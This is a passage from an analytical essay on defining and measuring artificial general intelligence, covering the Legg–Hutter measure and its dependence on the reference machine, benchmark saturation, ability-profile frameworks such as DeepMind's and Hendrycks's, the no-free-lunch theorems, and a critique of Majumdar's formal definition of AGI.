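Speed was harder to handle. If the test added up rewards, a fast agent could win by acting very often, even if it was barely better than chance. If the test averaged them, an agent could act at random until it got lucky and then stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use an average but count fewer actions when the agent goes idle. An agent that takes ten actions in the first half of the time and then stops is scored on only the first five.

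The anytime version starts with very simple environments and short time slots, then adjusts both to the examinee. Testers can therefore give the same test to an ape or a professor without choosing a version beforehand.

Early trials were disappointing. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others tested people and machines in a much simpler setting. Legg and Veness report that the people did no better than a basic learning algorithm, and suspect that the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concluded that the project's prototype did not measure intelligence properly. This doesn't refute the full design, but it shows that a test can have a sound mathematical basis and still have poor construct validity. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, have since proposed another open-ended test in this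 tradition, based on compression and prediction and aimed at current AI models.

### The weights depend on the reference machine

The main objection to the Legg–Hutter measure is that complexity depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer used to measure program length. Legg and Veness illustrate this with the programming languages Lisp and Prolog. Lisp is built around lists, so environments that involve lists have short descriptions in it and get more weight. Prolog is built around logical rules, so it would favour environments with a logical structure.

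Legg and Hutter were aware of this. Any general-purpose machine can simulate any other using a translating program, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But even a difference of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 1,000, and a much smaller change can reverse a ranking.

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A scores 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.9. On one machine, the first environment's description is one bit shorter, so it gets twice the weight of the second. On another machine, the second environment's description is one bit shorter, so the weights are reversed.

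| Weight of first environment | Weight of second environment | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The agents are the same in both rows, but A is ahead in one and B in the other. A leads whenever the first environment has more than about 55% of the weight.

An agent that beat both of them in both environments would lead under any weights. But Leike and Hutter proved that, across all computable environments, no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. For any agent, some environment rewards what it does and punishes a rival for doing something else. We therefore can't avoid choosing a machine by ranking real systems this way.

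In an extreme case, a version of AIXI built for one machine can score almost nothing on another. Suppose that, on the second machine, 99% of the weight falls on an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action and full reward forever after any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any program, even one that does nothing, there is a machine that puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. Although Hutter invented AIXI, they conclude that it is a relative theory of intelligence.

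### How far the objection can be answered

Legg and Hutter expect that switching between simple reference machines will make little difference to the measured intelligence of highly intelligent machines. Legg and Veness found some evidence for this using a very simple language with eight basic symbols, the first and only one they tried. In long trials, six agents ranked in the expected order, from a random agent to an approximation of AIXI. Small changes to the language made no qualitative difference.

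This is only mildly encouraging. Some of the agents were refinements of others, so almost any sensible weights would probably have ranked them the same way. The objection matters most for agents with different strengths, like A and B. Making small changes to one language is a much weaker check than switching from Lisp to Prolog. The ranking also depended on the length of the trials, because the approximation of AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter ones.

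It would help to know which machines count as natural. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because no stable set of weights exists. One could instead allow only machines that translate easily to and from a standard machine, but somebody would have to choose that standard.

Letting agents practise would also help, and it seems a fair rule for a test. Legg and Veness say that very powerful agents such as AIXI will do well on any machine if they can train on samples from it first. But they accept that the choice of machine still matters for more limited agents, which include every agent anyone can build.

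Perhaps the best reply is to choose the machine deliberately. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex machine could imitate the real world, so that each challenge would come up about as often as it does in life. The score would be more useful, but somebody would have to decide whose life to imitate. Legg and Hutter can't avoid such choices by weighting all problems equally. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out any best all-round method under equal weights, and Legg and Hutter's answer to them is that their own weights are unequal. It seems best to treat the formula as a family of measures, one for each machine. Anyone who claims that one system is more intelligent than another should then name the machine, or show that the ranking holds on several very different ones.

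### Whether intelligence itself is near a ceiling

Arle makes a separate claim that intelligence itself has an upper limit and that benchmark trends show AI nearing it. The limit view doesn't imply this, because it requires only that the tester's estimate converge.

Some upper limit is plausible. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) points out that in a world consisting only of chess, nobody could do better than perfect play, and that AIXI sets a similar bound on the Legg–Hutter scale. It leaves open whether humans are far below that bound or already quite close to it. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that physical laws will limit any thinking machine, but finds no reason to suppose that humans are at or close to the limit, and little reason to suppose that they are far below it. We can't infer how near a limit is from its existence, so Arle's argument has to rest on the benchmark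 trends.

Those trends can't support it, because percentage scores have to flatten near 100. Suppose a child learns 1,000 words a year, starting with the most common, and takes a yearly test on the 5,000 most common words. The child scores 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% in the first five years, then stays at 100% while their vocabulary keeps growing at the same rate.

A harder test can help show whether models have stopped improving or have only neared the maximum score on an easier one. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compares results on two versions of a set of abstract puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96.0% on the first version and 84.6% on the harder second one, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% and 68.8%. The models are only 3 points apart on the first version, but about 16 points apart on the second, where both have more room to improve. Leading models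 have also been narrowing the gap between their scores on the two versions, which would be unexpected if they had stopped improving. The survey warns that these gains may come mostly from training on huge numbers of artificial examples, so they don't prove that the models are becoming more intelligent.

Saturation can even be a sign of rapid progress. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's finding that performance gains sped up and many benchmarks saturated in recent years. They take this to suggest that capabilities grew faster than linearly. This reading is also uncertain, since how quickly a test saturates depends partly on how hard its designers made it.

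Slowing progress on a test with no maximum score would be better evidence for Arle, but still not enough. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) gives the example of the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. It grows ever more slowly and needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10, but it eventually passes every number. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on also slows down, but it never gets past 2. Diminishing returns are compatible with either pattern, and the choice of formula can affect whether a curve fitted to past scores levels off.

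AI progress might stop for reasons that have little to do with the limits of intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that even explosive growth could level off well below those limits. Military jets fly much faster than airliners, whose speed has stayed roughly the same since the 1960s, mostly because flying faster costs too much. AI could similarly run short of data, chips or money. Supporting Arle's thesis would require tests on which very different kinds of system all stalled at about the same level, well below the maximum score, despite growing resources.

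## The view that general intelligence is a profile of abilities

The profile view treats general intelligence as a set of separate scores for different abilities. A school report works the same way, since it can show that a child is good at French and bad at chemistry without a total mark. The Legg–Hutter formula instead gives an agent a single score. In practice, researchers who build profiles of AI systems have found it hard to do without a total or a pass mark.

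### Levels of performance and breadth

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at DeepMind, took a first step towards a profile of abilities. It compared nine definitions of AGI and concluded that a good one should rate how well a system performs separately from its generality, or breadth.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
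| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

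A system at the 90th percentile does better than about 90% of the comparison group. To earn a general rating at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks. The language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI overall.

The levels can settle some arguments about whether AGI has arrived, because people who define AGI differently could still agree about what a system can do and give it the same level. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had arrived by 2023 fits Emerging AGI, while OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming humans at most valuable work, is closer to Virtuoso AGI.

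Morris and colleagues didn't propose a benchmark, and they left open which tasks count and how many a system must pass. They write of passing "the majority" in one place and expect "a very high percentage" in another. Suppose a system is in the top 1% on six tasks out of ten and no better than a beginner on the other four. It is a Virtuoso AGI if a majority is enough, but only an Emerging AGI if it has to pass nine out of ten.

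The scheme also divides generality less finely than performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the scheme makes generality binary, since it classes a system as either narrow or general. They propose five levels of generality instead.

### Ten faculties and no total

In DeepMind's 2026 framework, which Morris and Legg also worked on, Burnell and colleagues drop the overall level and divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several building blocks. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real-world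 tasks that most people can do, but they acknowledge that this still needs experimental support.

Their evaluation has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty as far as possible, vary in difficulty and format, and be kept private ("held out") so that the answers can't have been in the system's training data. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks. Finally, testers work out what percentage of these adults the system beats on each faculty. A system might be at the 90th percentile for memory and the 20th for social cognition.

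Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile:

- A system below the human median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real-world settings.
- A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many settings.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range. Even then, they would want further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

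Burnell and colleagues give example profiles only for hypothetical systems. Many of the tests needed to profile a real system don't exist yet, and many of the good existing tests are public instead of held out. When DeepMind announced the framework, Burnell and colleagues added executive functions to the list of faculties with the largest gaps in test coverage and offered outside researchers $200,000 in prizes to write tests for the faculties on that list.

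The framework avoids a single overall score, but it still needs a score for each faculty. A system that hears perfectly but sees badly might get a middling score for perception, depending on how testers combine the tasks. Burnell and colleagues mention simple aggregation and more sophisticated statistical models, but do not choose between them.

Besides the difficulty of separating the parts, they have a practical reason for testing whole systems. People will use the model with its tools, so a test of the model alone would be weak evidence of how it performs in use. But a tool can replace the faculty under test, and the harness can also have a large effect on scores. If a system is allowed to search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. Giving the human sample the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test would still measure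 search.

### A score out of a hundred

The definition of AGI that Marcus helped to develop also starts from ten abilities, but it adds up the scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which rests on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

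*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues turned this theory into a list of abilities for machines. One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. Their list leaves out physical and sensory ones such as smell and touch, and splits one ability, long-term storage and retrieval, into two.

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a full score of 100% means AGI. Each ability's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for working out hidden rules and one for planning.

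| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for storage mean that neither model could remember what it had learned in an earlier session, such as the plot of a film discussed the previous weekend. Both lost points on retrieval because they made things up. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 made things up on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of specific facts.

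Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, so the definition should outlast any one benchmark. However, two graders can reach different totals for the same system.

Nobody seems to have published a total for a model later than GPT-5. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* also relies on GPT-5's 57%. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its total is a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra would score.

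### What an average hides

A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth has the same 90% average as one that scores 90% on all ten. If the zero is for long-term memory storage, the first system forgets everything it learns, but the average doesn't show this.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) objects that an average lets strengths make up for gaps in this way. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the product zero, so the first system's geometric mean is 0, while the second system's is still 90.

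Both means belong to a family with one adjustable setting, p:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The scores on n abilities are s₁ to sₙ. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower values of p give the weakest abilities more influence. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls without limit. Fourati started from an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5 and got 50% with p at 0.5, 16% with the geometric mean (p = 0) and 0% with p at −1. Averaging over all values of p from −1 to 1 gave 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

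GPT-5 scored zero on storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero. It is 16% only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%. The result therefore depends heavily on exactly how close to zero the weakest ability is, which a test marked in whole points can't measure.

Fourati's evidence that the stricter measure is more accurate is also weak. GPT-5 scores 24% on the stricter measure and 58% on the ordinary average. The 24% is closer to the scores of about 10% and 18% that versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. But percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, and scores on an easier set of puzzles would have been closer to the ordinary average. Fourati also applied the method to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but used 17 other benchmarks, so those results don't update the 57% figure.

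The objection to averaging is still sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept it. They warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. The geometric mean, however, penalizes gaps too heavily. A blind person would score zero for visual processing and therefore zero overall, but blind people obviously have general intelligence. How much a gap matters depends on the task. For example, someone can work as a translator without being able to mentally rotate objects, but they couldn't run a six-month project if they didn't remember the previous week.

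### Whether human faculties are the right parts

People are the only clear example of general intelligence, so it makes sense to start with their abilities. Mineault (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, gives another reason to start there. AI systems are "jagged", meaning that they do some very hard tasks well but do badly on easy ones. Mineault proposes that the gaps are in human brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so the usual training data contains little information about them. If this is right, a list of human faculties is a good place to look for what machines lack.

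A test that isolates an ability in people may not isolate it in a machine. Raven's Progressive Matrices is a reasoning test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that models did worse than most people when given the problems as pictures. When the same problems were described in text, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Nearly everyone who takes the test can see the shapes clearly, so differences in people's scores mostly reflect reasoning, but a model's low score may reflect poor vision.

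Memory raises a deeper disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues give 30 of their 100 points to three kinds of memory. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind think that distinctions such as short-term and long-term memory describe mechanisms in the human brain and may not apply to machines. They would measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time. Suppose a system has no lasting memory of its own but writes notes and rereads them every morning. On DeepMind's approach, it has a good memory if the notes work. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a "capability contortion", their term for using a strength to cover a weakness. Their main example is a model that keeps a whole project in its working memory, which takes a lot of computation and breaks down over weeks.

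DeepMind's approach seems better for assessing what a system can do now, but asking about mechanisms may help more in predicting when a workaround will fail.

Machines also have abilities that people lack. Language models take in text without seeing or hearing it, and some systems perceive distance with lasers. Burnell and colleagues expect to revise their list as more such abilities appear.

The two lists of ten also differ from each other. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total, while DeepMind treats it as something to measure across all the faculties. DeepMind also makes social cognition a faculty of its own, but Hendrycks and colleagues give two points to understanding other people's mental states and spread other social skills across several abilities.

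These choices affect the total. If storage and retrieval counted as one ability, as in the older version of the theory, GPT-5's average over nine abilities would be 61%. If they stayed separate but knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted as one, its average over eight would be 47%. Psychologists developed the theory without any verdict about AI in mind, but researchers choose the weights and how to adapt the tests, and they should disclose those choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar distinction.

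*AI Evaluation* (2014) identified a more basic problem with testing abilities. A benchmark of chess problems has a clearly defined task, but an ability such as "reasoning" has no set list of tasks, so somebody has to choose them.

### Whose percentile counts as human level

A percentile depends on the comparison group as much as on the system. Suppose ten people in a sample of 1,000 can read Finnish, and a system can read it a little, but worse than any of those ten. The system beats the other 990, which puts it at the 99th percentile of the sample, but it ranks last among those who can read Finnish.

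Morris and colleagues avoid this by comparing a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, except at the Emerging level. This works for Finnish or chess, but "human level" then refers to a different group for each task. Burnell and colleagues use one broad sample of people for every ability. This suits abilities everyone uses, such as attention, but sets a low standard for specialist ones. The "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues is a more demanding standard than it sounds, because a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which a college degree doesn't guarantee.

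The standard also depends on the tools the comparison group has. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a self-driving car with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative. A standard set this way will rise as the technology improves, even if people's unaided abilities don't.

Reaching a given percentile on every faculty is also much harder than reaching it on one. Half of people are above the median on any one faculty, but if the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher, but probably still well below half. Most people would therefore count as having "significant cognitive weaknesses" by the standard that Burnell and colleagues apply to machines. A system that passed would match a composite of many people, which may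 be a useful goal but isn't the same as matching a typical person.

### How thresholds come back

A profile of abilities has no pass mark, but people tend to add one. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), for example, groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and gives a system its worst result in each family. A system reaches a level only by passing the minimum score, called a gate, in every family. At the level labelled AGI, it must also keep improving itself without help.

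Khoja and Hiscott similarly treat a total above 95% as the arrival of AGI. A system could reach 96% with only 6 of the 10 points for long-term storage, which many people would hesitate to call human-level memory.

The choice of pass mark can greatly affect the result. GPT-5 scored at least 4 out of 10 on eight of the abilities but at least 5 on only five of them, so raising the pass mark from 4 to 5 would change the verdict on three abilities.

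Choosing a percentile therefore brings back a threshold, but this one is a choice, like the voting age, whereas Ruthenis thinks it is a fact about minds that researchers could get wrong. If the whole profile is public, people can also set their own pass marks. A hospital could insist on accurate recall and ignore musical judgement, which it couldn't do with only the total score.

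## The view that generality means nothing without a chosen set of tasks

On the relative view, an AI system's capability depends on the tasks it is given, just as a cook may do well in a diner but badly in a bakery. The view holds that there is no fact about how capable a system is "in general" until somebody specifies a set of tasks, how much each task counts and a resource budget. Without these, calling the system general is neither true nor false.

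This view goes further than the profile view. People who draw up profiles also have to choose tasks, but they use them to measure abilities that a system has or lacks regardless of which tasks they choose.

### No free lunch

Suppose a learner has to sort four mushrooms into safe and poisonous, and is told the answers for three of them. There are 16 ways to label four mushrooms. Whatever the three answers are, two of the 16 fit them, and those two differ only on the fourth mushroom. If all 16 are equally likely, every method of guessing the fourth is right half the time, so a method that looks for patterns does no better than one that always bets against them.

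The no-free-lunch theorems extend this result to learning and search in general. David Wolpert proved the first of them in the 1990s. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that all methods perform equally if every possible problem is equally likely. For example, walking downhill to find the lowest point in a landscape works no better than walking uphill, averaged over all possible landscapes, because in most of them the height of one spot doesn't help predict the height of the next.

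*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use the no free lunch theorem to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists. The standard reply is that real-world problems are not a random draw from all possible problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that almost all randomly drawn data are patternless. The chance that a computer could shorten a random string by 20 bits or more is less than 1 in 500,000, but real data usually compress very well. They also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to neural networks designed to recognise pictures. The networks fitted the correct labels better than random labels, which suggests that very different real problems have some structure in common.

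Wolpert has a good answer to part of this. Knowing that some problems are more likely than others isn't enough to choose a method, because the likely problems could be ones where betting against the pattern works better. Anyone who expects a method to work is also assuming something about the world. Scientists make such an assumption whenever they prefer the theory that best predicts new data, though Wolpert notes that nobody disputes it.

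The theorems therefore don't rule out an AI that does well on a huge range of real problems. But the reply relies on choosing a distribution of problems with simple structure, much as Legg and Hutter did with their weights. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) similarly concludes that learning algorithms can be justified relative to the assumptions a user supplies.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, use the theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They add that a system with finite energy could devote almost none to each of infinitely many tasks. They also reject people as a model of generality, noting that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a program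 that is not particularly hard to write.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that real people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. The two sides mostly differ in the resources they assume, so Hassabis could be right about people with unlimited resources while Goldfeder and colleagues are right about people as they are.

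Their energy argument is weaker, because it assumes tasks have nothing in common. Learning to read helps with law, medicine and cooking, so a learner doesn't have to spend that energy separately for each. They would replace AGI with the ability to quickly learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. But they leave open what makes a task useful, so they haven't fully specified a set of tasks either.

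### Majumdar's definition of AGI

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns the relative view into a formal definition. The claim that a system is an AGI becomes:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ is the distribution that weights the tasks, and Π is the performance measure. B is the budget, which covers computing power, memory, practice, time and outside tools. The claim is incomplete without all of these, just as "Anna is taller" is incomplete without someone to compare her to. The budget can matter a great deal. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored very differently with two harnesses.

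A system has to meet nine requirements. Breadth, the most important one for the proofs, means reaching a minimum score on tasks that make up all but a small share, δ, of the total weight. Others include learning new tasks quickly, coping with small changes to a task, and accurately estimating its own chances of success. Some requirements have odd consequences. For example, outside tools must raise the system's average score by a fixed amount, so a system with a perfect score without tools wouldn't qualify.

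Majumdar's central result is that no notion of AGI is independent of the distribution of tasks. The proof takes a system that scores higher on one task than on another and sets the pass mark between the two scores. The system passes if all the weight is on the first task and fails if it is all on the second. This assumes that a single task can count as a distribution. One task is not a reasonable test of generality, so the proof shows only that extreme weights can change whether a system passes.

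Another proof covers every possible weighting of a finite list of tasks. A system's lowest possible average is its score on its worst task, since all the weight could fall there. Majumdar concludes that no claim of AGI can hold across all distributions. But a system that scores at least 0.7 on its worst task will average at least 0.7 under any weights. This standard is very demanding, but it makes sense for a finite list of tasks. No system could meet it over all of Legg and Hutter's environments, because some of them never give any reward.

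Majumdar's framework also lets people specify a range of acceptable weights. Suppose a system scores 0.9 in law, 0.8 in coding and 0.7 in nursing, and everyone agrees that each should count for between 20% and 60% of the average. The average is lowest, at 0.76, when nursing counts for 60%, and highest, at 0.84, when law does. People who disagree about the exact weights can still agree that the system averages at least 0.76.

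### How easily a small shift changes the verdict

Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make a system lose its AGI status. He measures change by total variation, the largest difference between the weights that two distributions give to any group of tasks. If fried food falls from 80% to 79% of a diner's orders and baked food rises from 20% to 21%, the total variation is 0.01.

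The proof assumes only that the system fails some task, and it moves weight onto that task until the system no longer meets the breadth requirement. However, it works only for shifts larger than δ, the share of failures that the definition tolerates. If δ is 10%, the proof has to move more than 10% of the weight, which is not an arbitrarily small amount.

Smaller shifts can matter too, but their effect is limited. If scores lie between 0 and 1, moving a fraction e of the weight from some tasks to others can change the average by at most e, because the score on any task can differ from the score on another by at most 1. The diner's small change in orders lowers the cook's success rate from 76% to 75.3%.

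The share of tasks that a system passes is also an average, of ones and zeros, so it has the same limit. If the definition requires a system to pass 90% of tasks, a system that passes 95% keeps its status unless its share falls by more than 5 percentage points, but one that passes 90.1% could lose it if its share falls by just over 0.1 points. This fragility is therefore a problem for pass-or-fail claims near the cut-off, and reporting the score itself largely avoids it.

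A small change in task weights can greatly change how accurate a system's confidence appears. Suppose tasks on which the system is 99% confident make up only 0.1% of the total weight, and it gets nearly all of them right. Moving another 0.1% of the weight onto a task that it gets wrong with the same confidence would cut its accuracy at that confidence level to about half. The same can happen to any score that covers only a rare kind of task.

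Majumdar's separate proof that universal robustness is impossible contains a mistake. The definition of robustness allows a system to do much worse on some share of tasks after a small change, such as a rewording. But the last step of the proof counts even one such task with positive weight as a violation, which is correct only if the allowed share is zero.

Large shifts are more serious. Moving from the diner to the bakery shifts 60% of the weight and lowers the cook's average by 42 percentage points. Moving from exam questions to real work could shift nearly all of the weight, and then the limit would allow the average to change by almost any amount.

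### What the transfer result limits

Majumdar's result on transfer concerns a system that practises on n tasks drawn at random from μ. On average over possible practice sets, the gap between its score on those tasks and its score on new ones is at most:

√(2I / n)

Here I is the mutual information between the trained system and its practice tasks, which is roughly how much the system retains about those particular tasks. If I is 2, the gap is at most 0.2 after 100 practice tasks and 0.02 after 10,000.

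If a student memorises the answers to past exam papers, I is large and they may do much worse on a new paper. If they learn only the general method, I is small, so their marks on past papers are a good guide to their marks on new ones. Majumdar concludes nearly the opposite, that good results in practice can't reliably certify broad transfer when I is small.

The proof also assumes that the practice tasks and the new tasks come from the same distribution. The formula therefore doesn't cover generalising from one family of tasks to another, though Majumdar presents the result as a limit on that kind of generalisation.

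### Whether anyone can certify AGI

Majumdar's final result is that no computer program can certify AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, which *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) proves in a new way. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written. No single procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has such a property.

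This is because a procedure that could determine whether any given program would pass a certain exam could also determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved no procedure can do. For any program X, we could write a new program that runs X first and, if X stops, answers the exam well enough to pass. If X never stops, the new program never reaches the exam, so determining whether it passes would also determine whether X stops.

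Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that although Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, someone could still prove that a particular system passes or fails.

It is also doubtful that the theorem applies to Majumdar's definition, which covers only systems that stay within a budget. If the exam lasts an hour, the trick with X fails, because the examiner can wait an hour and then fail any program that hasn't answered. Fox proves that Rice's theorem alone can't settle whether properties with such resource limits are decidable. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, shows which questions a procedure can decide about programs that always stop. Questions about their answers to a finite list of inputs are decidable, but many questions about infinitely many inputs aren't. With a finite list of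 tasks, a time limit and automatic marking, an examiner can find out whether a program passes by running the whole exam.

More importantly, a useful test doesn't have to be right every time, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out statistical evidence. Suppose the definition requires a system to pass 90% of tasks, and it passes 940 out of 1,000 drawn at random from the named distribution. The tester could still be wrong, but a system with a true pass rate of 90% or less would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so well.

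Sampling works badly near the cut-off. Telling a true pass rate of 90.1% from 90% would take hundreds of thousands of tasks. Majumdar argues more broadly that no finite sample can settle the question for every distribution. This is right for such close cases, but the example in the proof uses two distributions that a sample could easily tell apart, one with no failures and one with more than the tolerated share. If that share is 10%, a sample of 1,000 tasks would contain no failures from the first and about 100 from the second.

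Majumdar infers that an AI can't improve itself by a process that depends on certifying its own generality. But the AI could test each new version of itself on a sample of tasks, as human developers do. That sample has to be drawn from some distribution of tasks, so Majumdar's demand that people name the distribution seems more useful than the impossibility result.

### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

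Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that researchers measure generality instead of intelligence. They define a model's generality as its expected score on a task drawn from an environment of tasks, Q. Unlike Legg and Hutter, they don't set the tasks' weights by a formula, so Q can be whatever mix of tasks matters to the tester.

Some proponents of this view deny that a fixed set of tasks can represent a model's ability, and they see no need to assume that intelligence is a real property that explains a model's scores. One of their reasons is that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't reliably do better on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

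They also imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains the robot for all three sports and succeeds. Another trains it only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make conflicting demands. The example is less convincing than it looks, because the successful engineer knew from the start that the robot would have to play polo. They also assume, without showing it, that no shared ability could help with all three sports.

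Two models can have the same average score even if one fails only the easiest tasks and the other only the hardest. Dhar and colleagues therefore also plot success against difficulty and propose a second measure, 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes along the difficulty scale. On their view, a general system reliably does everything up to some level of difficulty and then fails.

On its own, this formula gives strange results. A system that can do every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder gets about 3.5, while one that can do every task up to difficulty 10 gets about 0.11, because its successes are spread over a wider range of difficulty. The measure makes sense only alongside a measure of how difficult a task the system can manage. Somebody also has to rate the difficulty of tasks as different as polo and tax law.

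Their case for testing many tasks is stronger. In their derivation, part of the error shrinks only when testers add more tasks, so a test with 10,000 questions on three subjects still has the error that comes from sampling only three subjects.

Measuring generality would suit a company that knows what work it wants a model to do, but it helps less when new kinds of work come up. An average score over Q is good evidence about other tasks from Q, but expecting similar results elsewhere requires some reason to think that the tasks draw on a common ability. Many people mean roughly that ability when they say "intelligence", so using the word "generality" instead doesn't remove the need to investigate it.

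### Opposite lessons from failed tests

Pesce (2026), in *Quacks, Ergo Duck*, argues that the failure of AGI tests themselves proves that AGI exists. Researchers have struggled to measure human intelligence for 150 years, and Pesce thinks AI is now hard to test for the same reasons. The abilities don't divide neatly into parts, systems outgrow each test, and people keep changing the standard. Pesce concludes that researchers must be measuring the same thing in both cases.

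Tests fail in similar ways for systems that clearly aren't general. Human opponents stopped being a useful test for chess programs long ago, and a program of about 960 lines undermined some IQ tests. Failed tests are evidence of AGI only to the extent that they are more likely if AGI exists than if it doesn't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI exists, and expects tests to fail 90% of the time if it does and 80% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing them fail should raise their estimate only to about 53%. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) draws the same parallel with human testing but concludes only that people should be cautious about claims of human-level AI.

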